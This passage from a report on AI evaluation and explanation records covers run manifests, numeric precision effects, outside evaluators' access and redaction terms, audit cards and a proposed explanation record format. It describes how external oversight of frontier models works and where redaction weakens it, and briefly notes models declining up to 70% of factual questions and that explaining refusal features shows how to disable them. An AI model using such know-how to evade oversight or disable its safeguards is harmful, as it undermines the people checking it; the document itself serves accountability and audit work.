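*Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends a similar record for any run of a language model. Its "manifest" is a machine-readable file that software creates when the run starts and completes by adding hashes when the run ends.

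| Part of the manifest | Examples |
|---|---|
| Identity | Revisions of the model and tokenizer; hashes of the chat template and test items |
| Software and hardware | Versions of the serving program and drivers; type and number of chips |
| Execution | Number formats, method of computing attention, caching, batching, word-choice settings |
| Evaluation | How the software extracts and scores answers |
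| Results | Hashes of the raw outputs and of each score |

An outsider can use a manifest to set up a rerun under the same recorded conditions and to confirm that nobody has altered the stored outputs. They can also compare two manifests to see which recorded settings differ. The guide calls for software to reject a run if a required field is missing, or if the model's revision is a label such as "main", whose contents can change.

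*JudgeArena* (2026), a tool for comparing language models, already produces a file of this kind. The file records the exact command that started the run, the code version, and the value of every key setting, including those the user left at the default. Recording the defaults prevents confusion if a later version changes them.

One missing detail can make a discrepancy impossible to explain. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a method that speeds up a language model by having a small helper draft words for it to accept or reject. The model accepted about 28% of the drafts in an early test, but only 0.05% after an update to the serving software. Nobody had kept the full original launch command, so the team could not establish whether the update had caused the drop.

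Some of the settings recorded in these fields have large effects. In tests for *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changing only the software that computes attention altered the text of 39% to 55% of answers to mathematics problems. For the one model that was also rerun with the same software, less than 1% of answers changed.

A manifest can also be wrong about what ran. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own security system in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* and found that its published description did not match the software that had made the decisions. Checks during the run, such as Zhang and Chu's test multiplication, give an auditor evidence beyond the operator's own account.

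### Why a manifest does not guarantee an identical replay

A manifest records the settings but not everything that happened during the run. It may show that the server batched requests continuously, but not which requests shared a batch. The contents of the server's cache depend on earlier requests. Fixing the random seed does not control rounding.

For an exact replay, *Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends a "replay bundle", which adds the order of requests, the batches, the state of the cache and a copy of the software environment. Even with a bundle, the replay may not be exact if the hardware is different or a software operation gives inconsistent results.

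Many audits don't need identical text. The guide distinguishes between reproducing every token, reproducing task results within a tolerance, and reproducing overall statistics. For example, a server can save time by reusing calculations for an opening passage that several requests share. Reusing them changed the text of 34% to 47% of answers to mathematics problems, but moved average accuracy by less than one percentage point. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports that about 58% of a model's outputs differed between two chips, but all nine conclusions that the researchers rechecked stayed the same.

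The average can stay the same even when the answers for individual applicants change. In the test of reused calculations, 1.1% to 2.0% of answers went from right to wrong, while a similar number went from wrong to right.

### From decisions to explanations

Zhang and Chu measured decisions and group statistics, not explanations. Their method for recording execution settings applies directly to explanations, but their reassuring results on the effect of arithmetic alone may not hold. Rounding errors rarely change decisions, because each decision has one threshold and few people are close enough to it. They could change explanations more easily, because an explanation may rank hundreds of inputs, and any two that are nearly tied can swap places.

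The condition for a swap is similar to that for a flip. Suppose two inputs have attributions *a* and *b*, with *a* larger, and errors of δₐ and δ_b. Their order swaps if a − b < δ_b − δₐ. For example, a lender's letter gives an applicant four reasons, and the fourth- and fifth-ranked inputs have attributions of 0.1203 and 0.1201. If the errors are −0.0002 and +0.0001, the attributions become 0.1201 and 0.1202, and the letter gives a different fourth reason, even if the decision stays the same.

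An unchanged decision is therefore weak evidence that its explanation is unchanged. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) treats the two separately. The researchers replaced exact ages with a typical value for each age range, then compared how far each method's attribution to age moved with how much it varied when only the random seed changed. SHAP's attribution moved by more than this variation in all six conditions, but LIME's did so in only two. The experiment altered inputs rather than arithmetic, but a hardware experiment would need the same comparison. Without it, auditors could mistake variation from random sampling for an effect of the chip.

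*XU-RS* (2026) reports an attribution calculation on a Llama model that produced unusable, non-finite values in the FP16 number format and ordinary ones in BF16. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) tested language models that named the most important parts of their own input. In this small experiment, rounding the models' weights to fewer digits reduced the average faithfulness of the explanations, with larger losses in smaller models. However, *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) found only small differences in models' internal activity across chips, which did not affect its qualitative conclusions.

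In an extreme case, the number format can change the behaviour the analyst is trying to explain. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) ran Pythia-70M, a very small language model, in FP32 and BF16. The model's average prediction error rose from 4.55 in FP32 to 6.68 in BF16, so the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell by a factor of about eight. Its raw scores for possible tokens have a median of about 1,061, and the top two typically differ by only 0.73. In that range, BF16 can represent only every eighth whole number, such as 1,056 and 1,064, so the leading candidates often round to the same score. A circuit that an analyst found in FP32 might be a poor guide to the same model in BF16.

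Analysts also choose number formats for their own tools. *PAHQ* (2025) speeds up one method of finding circuits by using lower precision for most of the model, which cuts the time by about 80% with a slight loss of performance. The settings used for an explanation can therefore differ from those used for the original decision. If a bank makes a decision in FP8 and an analyst explains it later in FP32, the record should give both sets of settings and the score from each run. If the scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the analyst has explained a decision that the bank did not make.

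## Reports by evaluators outside the developer

Zhang and Chu could check their audit by rerunning it because they had the model's weights. Few people outside the developer have the weights of the most capable models. A regulator or customer who wants to know how such a model behaves usually has to rely on an outside evaluator.

A true summary can still mislead people who rely on it. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated that one indicator implied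 a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases fit 1.97, but people who had only the public version couldn't have known how close the figure was to two.

The difference also affected METR's verdict. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

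### Audit cards

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) asked what a reader needs to know before relying on someone else's evaluation. They reviewed 25 earlier works, interviewed ten experts and proposed the "audit card", a structured account of how the evaluators worked. It has three general principles (the first three rows of the table) and six features. They also scored 20 reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, to see how much of this information evaluators already report.

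| Part of the card | What the evaluators report | Average score, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Justifications | Why they chose these methods and measures | 1.10 |
| Assumptions | What must be true for the test to bear on real use | 0.56 |
| Limitations | What the evidence cannot support | 1.30 |
| Who | Their expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The model or system, the purpose, and when the findings expire | 1.25 |
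| How | The procedure and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access | Their access to the model, and their time, money and computing power | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the evaluators got the job and who paid them | 0.15 |
| Review | Independent checks, contact details and a route for corrections | 1.10 |

A report got 0 for a part it left out, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a comprehensive one. The overall average was 0.86. Staufer and colleagues judged only the reporting, so a report could still score 2 for review if it said there had been no outside review and explained why.

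Thirteen of the 20 reports had no information on the evaluators' access to the model, and 17 had none on how evaluators were selected or paid. The three that covered selection or payment were all developers' own documents. None of the seven reports by outside evaluators covered either, although independence is the main reason for bringing in an outsider. These omissions don't mean that the evaluators were biased or had poor access. But "we found no dangerous behaviour" is stronger evidence after two months with the weights than after two days with a public chatbot, and readers of most reports could not tell how much access the evaluators had.

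Evaluators don't always follow the practices they agree on. Stating assumptions was a central recommendation in 23 of the 25 earlier works, yet the reports scored an average of only 0.56 on it. Practice also varied within Google DeepMind, whose four documents scored from 0.56 to 1.44.

An audit card has no part for the reasons behind a model's output. An evaluator who used an explanation method could describe it under "how", but the card would not include the resulting attribution or circuit. Explanation records could usefully borrow one entry under "what", in which evaluators state in advance what would make their findings obsolete, such as further training or a change in the system's components.

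### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators now get much more access than they did when Staufer and colleagues collected their reports, and disclose more about the terms of that access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which takes no donations from AI companies or their staff.

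METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. A Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes the redaction terms, under which Anthropic can require redactions only for narrow categories set in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may describe the redactions in general terms and say whether it thinks they were justified. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

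A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own subject, and METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give their terms in some detail. The table compares these with METR's terms at Anthropic. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

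| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Publication | METR publishes; no veto | Two public reports | One report, on released models only |
| What the company can have removed | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, though not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
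| What the evaluator can say about it | What was removed in general terms, and whether this was justified | How it affects the conclusions | Whether it meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers, but it belongs to the same organisation, so it is a poor substitute for a regulator. Transluce will also examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish anything about the results.

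*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's explanation that it cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. An explanation record could also separate information that is attested or independently established from information that is not, because an engineer's statement that a filter was off is much weaker evidence than a log entry.

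Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-level access, but researchers told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the programme falls far short of this. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees that Altman has not kept the promise, but is glad that OpenAI is running the programme voluntarily. Goodfire's part is the most relevant to explanations because its researchers will study the inside of OpenAI's models. But their main readers will be OpenAI's staff, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

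### Conclusions without the evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026) gives an early indication of how much information readers will get from such reports. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In response, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

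For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, although three weeks earlier it had announced only narrow categories of redaction. The assessment may have begun under different terms. Readers should check the terms in each report, since one agreement may not cover all of an evaluator's work.

METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions a more serious problem. If the evidence had been clear-cut, readers could have relied on a trustworthy evaluator's account almost as much as on the evidence itself. With ambiguous evidence, another competent analyst might have reached a different conclusion. METR's table shows readers where the conclusions rest on redacted evidence, but nobody outside the two organisations can check whether another analyst would agree with them.

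Redaction does less damage in other cases. In early 2026, METR reviewed a version of an Anthropic risk report that included five passages redacted from the public version. METR tried to mark every place where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions, so that readers could at least tell which parts of the review they could check.

The document under review can also change. METR (2026) received two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3, and published a review of each. It recommended the review of the earlier version because it covered the report as first received. If METR had published only one undated review, a reader could have matched its criticisms to a text that Anthropic had already corrected. METR also disclosed that it would have been less confident in its verdict if the model had not already been in public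 use for weeks without major incidents. That evidence does not come from Anthropic's tests, and a reader applying the verdict to an unreleased model would need to know about it.

### When two companies test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic used long simulated conversations about difficult, high-stakes situations, and VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned in these tests than Anthropic's leading model. OpenAI's tests included factual questions for which the models could not search the web. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of these questions, while o3 answered more of them and got more wrong.

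Whether that makes Claude more reliable depends on a definition. Suppose two models each get 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 18 | 12 | 70 | 12% | 12 / 30 = 40% |
| Bold model | 65 | 30 | 5 | 30% | 30 / 95 = 32% |

The cautious model looks better on one measure and the bold model on the other, so two institutions that both reported an "error rate" could rank them in opposite orders even if they agreed about what each model wrote. A third institution could work out why the rankings differ from the raw counts, but not from the percentages alone.

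Other differences were harder to correct. The companies mostly used different tests, so few of their results could be compared. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic welcomed this variety because designing test scenarios involves too many choices for one team to explore. Each company also knew its own models far better than its rival's. Both had relaxed some safeguards for the exercise, so the results did not exactly describe the models customers were using. OpenAI found that some apparent failures were mistakes by its grading software.

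How closely an outside evaluator should follow the developer's method depends on the purpose of the assessment. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, lists confirming a developer's results and adding independent methods among the purposes of outside assessments. An evaluator should copy the developer's method as closely as possible to test whether a result is reproducible, but use a different method to test whether the conclusion is stable. If an outside result differs from the developer's, the reader needs to know which of these the evaluator was testing. OpenAI describes its outside assessments as open-ended testing in which teams apply their own methods, so they mostly test stability.

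A single evaluator can also examine several companies in the same way. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. Little of the redacted information was important to METR's conclusions, and the report marks the exceptions. But any blind spot in METR's approach would affect all four assessments, and a second evaluator would be more likely to notice it.

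Governments are working on evaluation methods. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) published guidance for outside evaluators. The network has ten members and used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects agreement between the institutes to make evaluations easier to compare.

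### Formats for evaluation results

Software can prevent some of these problems by saving more than a final score. Inspect, a free testing tool from Britain's AI Security Institute, logs every run. Each log holds the model's name, settings, software versions and, for each question, the full conversation, answer and score. If the two models in the example above had Inspect logs, anyone could calculate either error rate.

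Every Eval Ever, a newer format from a coalition of evaluation researchers, is meant to collect results from many sources. It has fields for where a result came from, whether the evaluator was the developer or an outsider, the model, the settings and the metric. An optional second file can hold the results for each question. The format can import results from Inspect and other tools, so evaluators don't have to switch software.

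Inspect's score entry has an optional field called "explanation" for the reason behind the grade, such as a grading model's comment that an answer left out a step. An auditor might easily mistake this text for an account of why the tested model answered as it did. Inspect also saves the model's own written reasoning where the provider returns it, but provides no evidence that this reasoning is faithful. Neither format has a dedicated place for an attribution, its baseline or a circuit. An analyst could put these in the free-form entries, but other people's software might not recognise the names the analyst chose, as with Neuronpedia's settings.

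Published papers often omit the information these files would contain. The 2026 audit *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* began when its two researchers found scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on the same coding test. After an afternoon of trying, they could not work out which to cite. The scores came from different scaffolds, the software around a model that lets it use tools and take several steps.

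They then scored 12 well-known benchmark papers on five fields, giving each field 0 if it was absent, 0.5 if it was partially disclosed and 1 if it was disclosed. Eight papers were about agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools, and four were about ordinary question-and-answer tests.

| Field | What the paper has to disclose |
|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, subset of tasks and version of the grading software |
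| Harness specification | Scaffold, system prompt, tools, stopping rule and software environment |
| Inference settings | Model, serving software, word-choice settings, seed and date |
| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, time and money |
| Failure breakdown | Named kinds of failure, with a count for each, linked to tasks |

A perfect score would mean that a competent reader could attempt a faithful rerun. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the others 0.66. None of the agent papers disclosed the cost of running the models or identified the software environment by a hash. Several gave a named tag instead, which can later be attached to different software. Only two of the 12 papers disclosed their inference settings in full.

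The failure breakdown comes closest to an explanation. A paper might report that an agent failed 40 tasks by running out of time and 25 by misusing a tool. This is more informative than a score alone, but it groups failures by what was observed rather than by cause. An agent could run out of time because it misread the instructions or because a web page loaded slowly.

One auditor scored every paper in a single pass, and some of the scores were judgement calls. SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, got 0 for its harness because the paper describes no scaffold. Another auditor could have marked the field "not applicable", which would have removed it from the average and raised the paper's score. The researchers published their scoring rules so that others could dispute individual decisions.

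### Why institutions hold records back

Better formats would not help with records that their owners don't want to share. The most common reason for withholding them is to protect trade secrets. Developers can reasonably object that rivals would copy an expensive training method if an evaluator described it. Anthropic also gave a safety reason, telling METR that the November redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. If fast progress is the danger, publishing the evidence for it could make the danger worse. But the company has a stake in the conclusion and also decides what is secret, so readers cannot tell whether a redaction was necessary or just convenient. Explanations are especially vulnerable to redaction because a circuit lists layers and components, and Anthropic's agreement with METR allows the company to redact information about model architectures.

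Personal data needs protection, though the people it describes are usually not the ones asking for secrecy. An applicant who gave a bank a year of transactions did not agree to let researchers in another country read them. But an evaluator cannot rerun an attribution without the input. Replacing names and amounts with invented ones protects the applicant, but the model may respond differently to the altered input, so the evaluator may end up explaining a different decision. It is often better to have the evaluator work where the data is held, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do with their own records.

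Security raises a similar conflict. If an evaluator finds wording that makes a chatbot give instructions for a weapon, publishing that wording would help attackers before the developer could fix the fault. But a developer that uses the same safeguard in another product needs the details, and a vague warning is easy to ignore. An explanation can be more dangerous than the wording, because describing which internal features make a model refuse such requests also shows people how to disable those features, at least if they have the weights.

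Developers have good reasons to let in only a few evaluators, since each extra person could leak something. METR takes similar precautions, sorting information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing. Under these conditions, few evaluators will ever have the access to check each other's work. Developers also influence who gets in. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, though the stated grounds are security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, points out in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

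Access also determines which model an evaluator examines. OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that outside assessors of o3 received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint comes too late, because a model can already do harm while the company is using it internally. That is a strong argument for testing early. But when evaluators test early checkpoints, readers can't tell whether a finding about "o3" concerns a model that customers used unless the record names the checkpoint.

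Institutions may use the same word for different things. Singapore AISI advises people testing a whole AI system to access it as ordinary users would, with its safeguards on. Someone testing the model alone might want the safeguards off. Both could report that "the model refused 95% of harmful requests", but their figures would not be comparable. Common definitions would fix this, but adopting them too early could lock in poor tests. Companies can also fill in identical fields in incompatible ways, as the EU's database of removed posts shows.

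Liability may be the strongest deterrent to explanations in particular. A lawyer for someone harmed by a chatbot could use a document in which the developer's own staff traced the harmful answer to a known fault, so company lawyers may prefer that nobody write one. According to the news aggregator Pulse Augur, METR has acknowledged that disclosure rules could discourage developers from looking for risks. A developer could also sue evaluators over a mistaken finding or a leak. The best reply to these concerns is that financial auditors face the same pressures, and the rules still require them to keep evidence that contradicts their conclusions. If keeping such a record is compulsory, a company doesn't look worse than its rivals for having one.

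### Tiers, redaction logs and hashes

Companies can give some readers more information than others. In the METR proposal that Pulse Augur summarises, developers could disclose sensitive information to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries without publishing it. The EU's AI Act already works partly this way, since Article 78 places a duty of confidentiality on the authorities. Tiered access protects secrets well, but giving regulators or other readers an unredacted report helps only if they are willing and able to check it.

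For everyone else, the next best thing is to know what is missing. Suppose an evaluator traces a chatbot's dangerous answer to one internal feature and has to withhold part of the record. A redaction log might look like this:

| Withheld item | Reason | Who has a copy | Does the conclusion depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's prompt | Contains a method of attack | Developer, evaluator, government institute | Yes |
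| Layer and number of the feature | Model architecture | Developer, evaluator | Yes |
| The user's name | Personal data | Developer | No |
| A lawyer's memo on the incident | Legal privilege | Developer | Unknown; the evaluator has not seen it |

A reader can infer from this log that the government institute could confirm that the chatbot gives the dangerous answer, but not why. METR's table of evidence it could not discuss serves a similar purpose. METR notes that some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe without revealing what METR had agreed to hide. A public log will therefore sometimes have to be vague.

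A log does not stop anyone from changing the withheld material later. The evaluator can make such changes detectable by including a hash of each withheld file in the public report. A court that later obtains a file can then check it against its hash.

A short withheld entry can be guessed from its hash. If the entry is a failure rate given as a whole percentage from 0 to 100, anyone can hash all 101 possible values and see which one matches. To make guessing impractical, the evaluator adds a long random string to the entry before hashing it and keeps both secret. The evaluator can still prove the figure later by revealing the entry and the string.

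Hashing each item separately is also better than hashing a whole archive. If an evaluator has 500 transcripts and publishes 500 hashes, it can show a regulator transcript 212 and keep the other 499 private. It also can't quietly drop 30 inconvenient transcripts afterwards, because 30 hashes would have no matching files. However, if the evaluator started with 600 transcripts and discarded 100 before publishing, the regulator couldn't tell from the hashes.

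Hashes take little effort to publish and reveal none of the developer's secrets. Their value depends on whether someone will eventually have the right to open the files. If a contract requires the evaluator to delete everything when the project ends, and the developer keeps the only copy, the developer can refuse to produce it, and nobody will be able to check the files against the published hash.

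## A common record, field by field

Hashes can reveal later changes to a file, but people first have to agree on what the file should contain. Standards bodies, a government ministry and several research groups have each proposed part of the contents.

### What the standards bodies have written

The standards bodies ISO and IEC published the specification TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*, in September 2025. It sorts explanation methods by properties such as audience, scope and depth, and gives guidance on where each applies. It includes auditors among the people whose aims an explanation should serve. This groundwork is useful because researchers and companies use words such as "explainability" and "interpretability" inconsistently. But the chapters cover choosing, using and evaluating methods, and none covers how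 to store a result. A related standard, ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), classifies the information people may need about an AI system.

In February 2021, the engineering association IEEE approved a project, P2976, to define which AI systems count as explainable and to produce an XML schema, a set of machine-readable rules for laying out a file. According to AI Standards Hub's *Standard for XAI*, one purpose was to help engineers export and import AI systems. The current description, IEEE's *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, dates from November 2025 and no longer mentions a schema. The project is unfinished, and IEEE's *New Standards Committee (NesCom) Recommendations* (2025) supported extending it to December 31, 2027. IEEE approved a separate guide to explainable AI in 2024, but its summary covers architecture,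 types of method and evaluation, and does not mention a record format.

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, proposes templates for documenting datasets and models. The basic model template has eight fields. Only one is required, and it must contain enough information to determine whether a given model is the one described. A more detailed version adds optional entries for a cryptographic signature, efforts to make the model explainable, the stability of test results, and the access that outside evaluators had.

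The draft defines a model as its architecture and weights. It leaves out safeguards and other parts of the system because NIST considers documentation practices for whole systems less mature. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards, could therefore share one document. The draft also has no place for the explanation of a single output.

### Formats that store an explanation

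The *Algorithm Management Toolkit (AMT) Reporting Standard* from the Dutch interior ministry (MinBZK) does store attributions. Its early version 0.1a3 extends Hugging Face's metadata with fields for charts. A chart entry needs a type, such as "SHAP", and a name and value for each bar. A program could compare two such charts, but the format has no field for a baseline, a random seed or a faithfulness test, so a difference in baselines would not show, as with Virginia's form. The ministry's example charts mean absolute SHAP values, which average over many cases and discard the sign.

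The Dutch format requires a link to the model's repository but makes a hash of the model file optional. It specifies MD5, an old hash algorithm. People can deliberately make two different files with the same MD5 hash, so it would catch an accidental change but not a careful fraud.

In *Explanation Schema v1*, from the free software library Calibrated Explanations, each record holds a single prediction with lower and upper bounds, plus rules about the inputs, each with its own weight and bounds. The bounds express uncertainty in the estimates, but they don't show what another explanation method would have produced. The schema makes information about the software and the date optional, doesn't check it, and has no field for a hash of the model.

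*Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) puts a prediction, its SHAP values and descriptions of the inputs into a fixed "ExplanationCard". Language models then write separate texts for patients, clinicians and data scientists from the same card. In one case, the draft for a patient listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a positive stroke prediction, although both had negative SHAP values. A second language model compared the draft with the card and sent it back. Nobody could have caught the error from the text alone, so a record should include the numbers, and any text written from them should be treated as a version of them.

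The strictest format comes from research on brain scans. In *XAI-REFINE*, Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to estimate people's ages from scans and stored each finding as a record with six parts: the quantity examined, how it was measured, the scope (such as participants aged 60 to 80), the finding, a reproducibility score and a faithfulness score. A finding moves to the next stage only if both scores reach set thresholds, but findings that fail stay in the audit trail.

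The reproducibility score is the lowest of three numbers:

- support, the share of usable training runs that back the finding;
- coverage, the share of all runs that produced a usable measurement;
- stability, which for a single number is 1 − MAD / (M + MAD), where M is the median size of the measurements and MAD is their median distance from the median.

Suppose one of five runs produces nothing usable and the other four measure effects of 0.14, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.01, where 0.01 is too small to count as support. Support is 3/4 = 0.75 and coverage is 4/5 = 0.8. The median effect is 0.11, and the distances from it are 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.10, with a median of 0.02. Stability is 1 − 0.02/0.13 ≈ 0.85. The overall score is the lowest of the three, 0.75, because in an average a high score can hide a low one.

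Findings from a single run scored 0.11 for confirmation, which measures whether they reappear on new data. Combining several runs raised this to 0.45, and the full filter raised it to 0.65, while average faithfulness rose from 0.61 to 0.85. Many findings that passed the filter still failed to reappear. Each run also trained a new model, so the score measures whether the training procedure tends to produce the finding. A bank explaining one past decision needs to repeat the analysis on the model that made it.

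*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) compares more than 25 formats for logging decisions and proposes a new one with ten required top-level fields. The new format covers the inputs, the rules applied, the other systems involved and any human override. For a decision made purely by machine learning, it records who or what authorised the output but not the model's internal reasoning. An explanation record could usefully refer to a log in this format.

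### The ten fields

An explanation record could combine the useful parts of these formats with the information that proved necessary in the earlier cases. If a field marked "value" in the table contains nothing usable, software should reject the record. In a field marked "value or reason", the author may instead enter "unknown", "withheld" or "not done", with an explanation.

| Field | Type | What the auditor wants to know | Required |
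|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and scope | Text, with an identifier for the output | What does the analyst assert, and about which output? | Value |
| Model identity | List of names, versions and hashes | Did this model, in this configuration, produce the output? | Value |
| Input | The data, or a hash and the name of whoever holds the data | Did the analyst explain the right case? | Value |
| Method | Name, version, baseline and settings, as labelled values | Can someone else repeat the analysis? | Value |
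| Execution settings | Labelled values, for the decision and for the explanation | Could hardware or software account for a different result? | Value or reason |
| Raw result | Numbers or a graph, in a data file | Does the claim follow from what the method produced? | Value |
| Range under alternatives | List of alternatives, each with its result | Would another competent analyst have reached the same conclusion? | Value or reason |
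| Faithfulness test | List of tests, each with its procedure, score and a comparison | Does the explanation describe what the model computed? | Value or reason |
| Author, access and redactions | Names, a list of what the author could examine, and a redaction log | Who stands behind this, and what is missing? | Value |
| Expiry | List of dates and events | Does the claim still apply? | Value |

The hazard-analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* stores only hashes of prompts and answers by default, which protects sensitive text. An explanation record could also store only a hash of the input, but it would then have to list who keeps the original for reruns and for how long.

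The range should list every alternative the analyst tried, because readers can't tell from a summary such as "stable in 90% of analyses" which choices mattered. Analysts should declare the list before they see the results, as in the protocols that Mahale proposed for circuits and that Zhang and Chu proposed for fairness audits. Otherwise they could keep adding alternatives that agree with their original result.

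A lender that refuses 10,000 applications a month and declares 12 alternatives would need 120,000 extra analyses a month to complete this field for every refusal. Solozobov suggests three levels of evidence, with light records for all decisions and full ones for those with high stakes. Under this approach, the lender could test a random 2% of refusals, which takes 2,400 analyses, and run 12 more for each refusal that an applicant disputes. The other records would contain "not done" and a link to the sample's results.

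The record should list a faithfulness score alongside the score of a random explanation and the values used to replace deleted parts of the image. If a random explanation scores 0.7, a score of 0.75 is unimpressive. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) recommends fixing the intended use of a heat map first, then checking the model's accuracy, and only then testing the heat map. The tests include random heat maps as a control and different ways of filling in the deleted parts.

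The expiry field covers changes to the model, faults later found in the method, and the deletion of files needed for a rerun. Files could be deleted quickly because, as Solozobov notes, the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs from high-risk systems is six months. If a bank kept its logs no longer than that, an applicant refused in March who complained in October could find that the bank still had the explanation but had deleted the log needed to rerun it.

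### What earlier formats already cover

In the next table, R means a format requires at least part of the field, P means it has an optional or partial place for the field, and a dash means it has no place for the field. For proposals, R means the proposal calls for the information. General free-text boxes do not count, since an author could put anything in them.

| Format | Claim | Model | Input | Method | Execution | Result | Range | Faithfulness | Author | Expiry |
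|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit letter | R | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | R | – |
| EU database of removed posts | R | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | R | – |
| Original model card | – | R | – | P | – | – | – | – | R | – |
| AI Act, Annex IV | – | R | – | P | R | – | – | – | R | – |
| G7 list for AI | – | R | – | – | R | – | – | – | R | – |
| Neuronpedia's graph file | P | R | R | P | – | R | – | – | P | – |
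| Zhang and Chu's audit record | R | R | R | R | R | R | R | – | – | – |
| Audit card | P | R | – | P | – | – | – | – | R | R |
| NIST draft, by Amironesei and Dunietz | – | R | – | P | – | – | – | – | P | – |
| Dutch standard, by MinBZK | – | R | – | P | – | P | – | – | P | – |
| Calibrated Explanations | R | – | P | P | – | R | – | – | – | – |
| XAI-Refine, by Qiao and colleagues | R | – | – | R | – | R | R | R | – | – |

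Every field is required by at least one format, so most of the work is in combining the fields. Zhang and Chu's record comes closest to the combined record, but it supports a verdict about fairness and does not explain any output. Only XAI-Refine requires a faithfulness test, and only audit cards call for an expiry condition.

An entry marked R may still be too imprecise for an audit. For example, Neuronpedia accepts a model name alone, and XAI-Refine's range covers retrained models but not other defensible analyses of the same model.

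### The loan example as a complete record

The applicant in the earlier example had the values (2, 3), and the model multiplied them to get a score of 6. The record below explains that score. The names, dates, version numbers and hash are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and scope | For application 4,417, x₂ contributed at least as much as x₁ to the score of 6, relative to the declared baselines. The claim does not cover other applicants or the bank's decision. |
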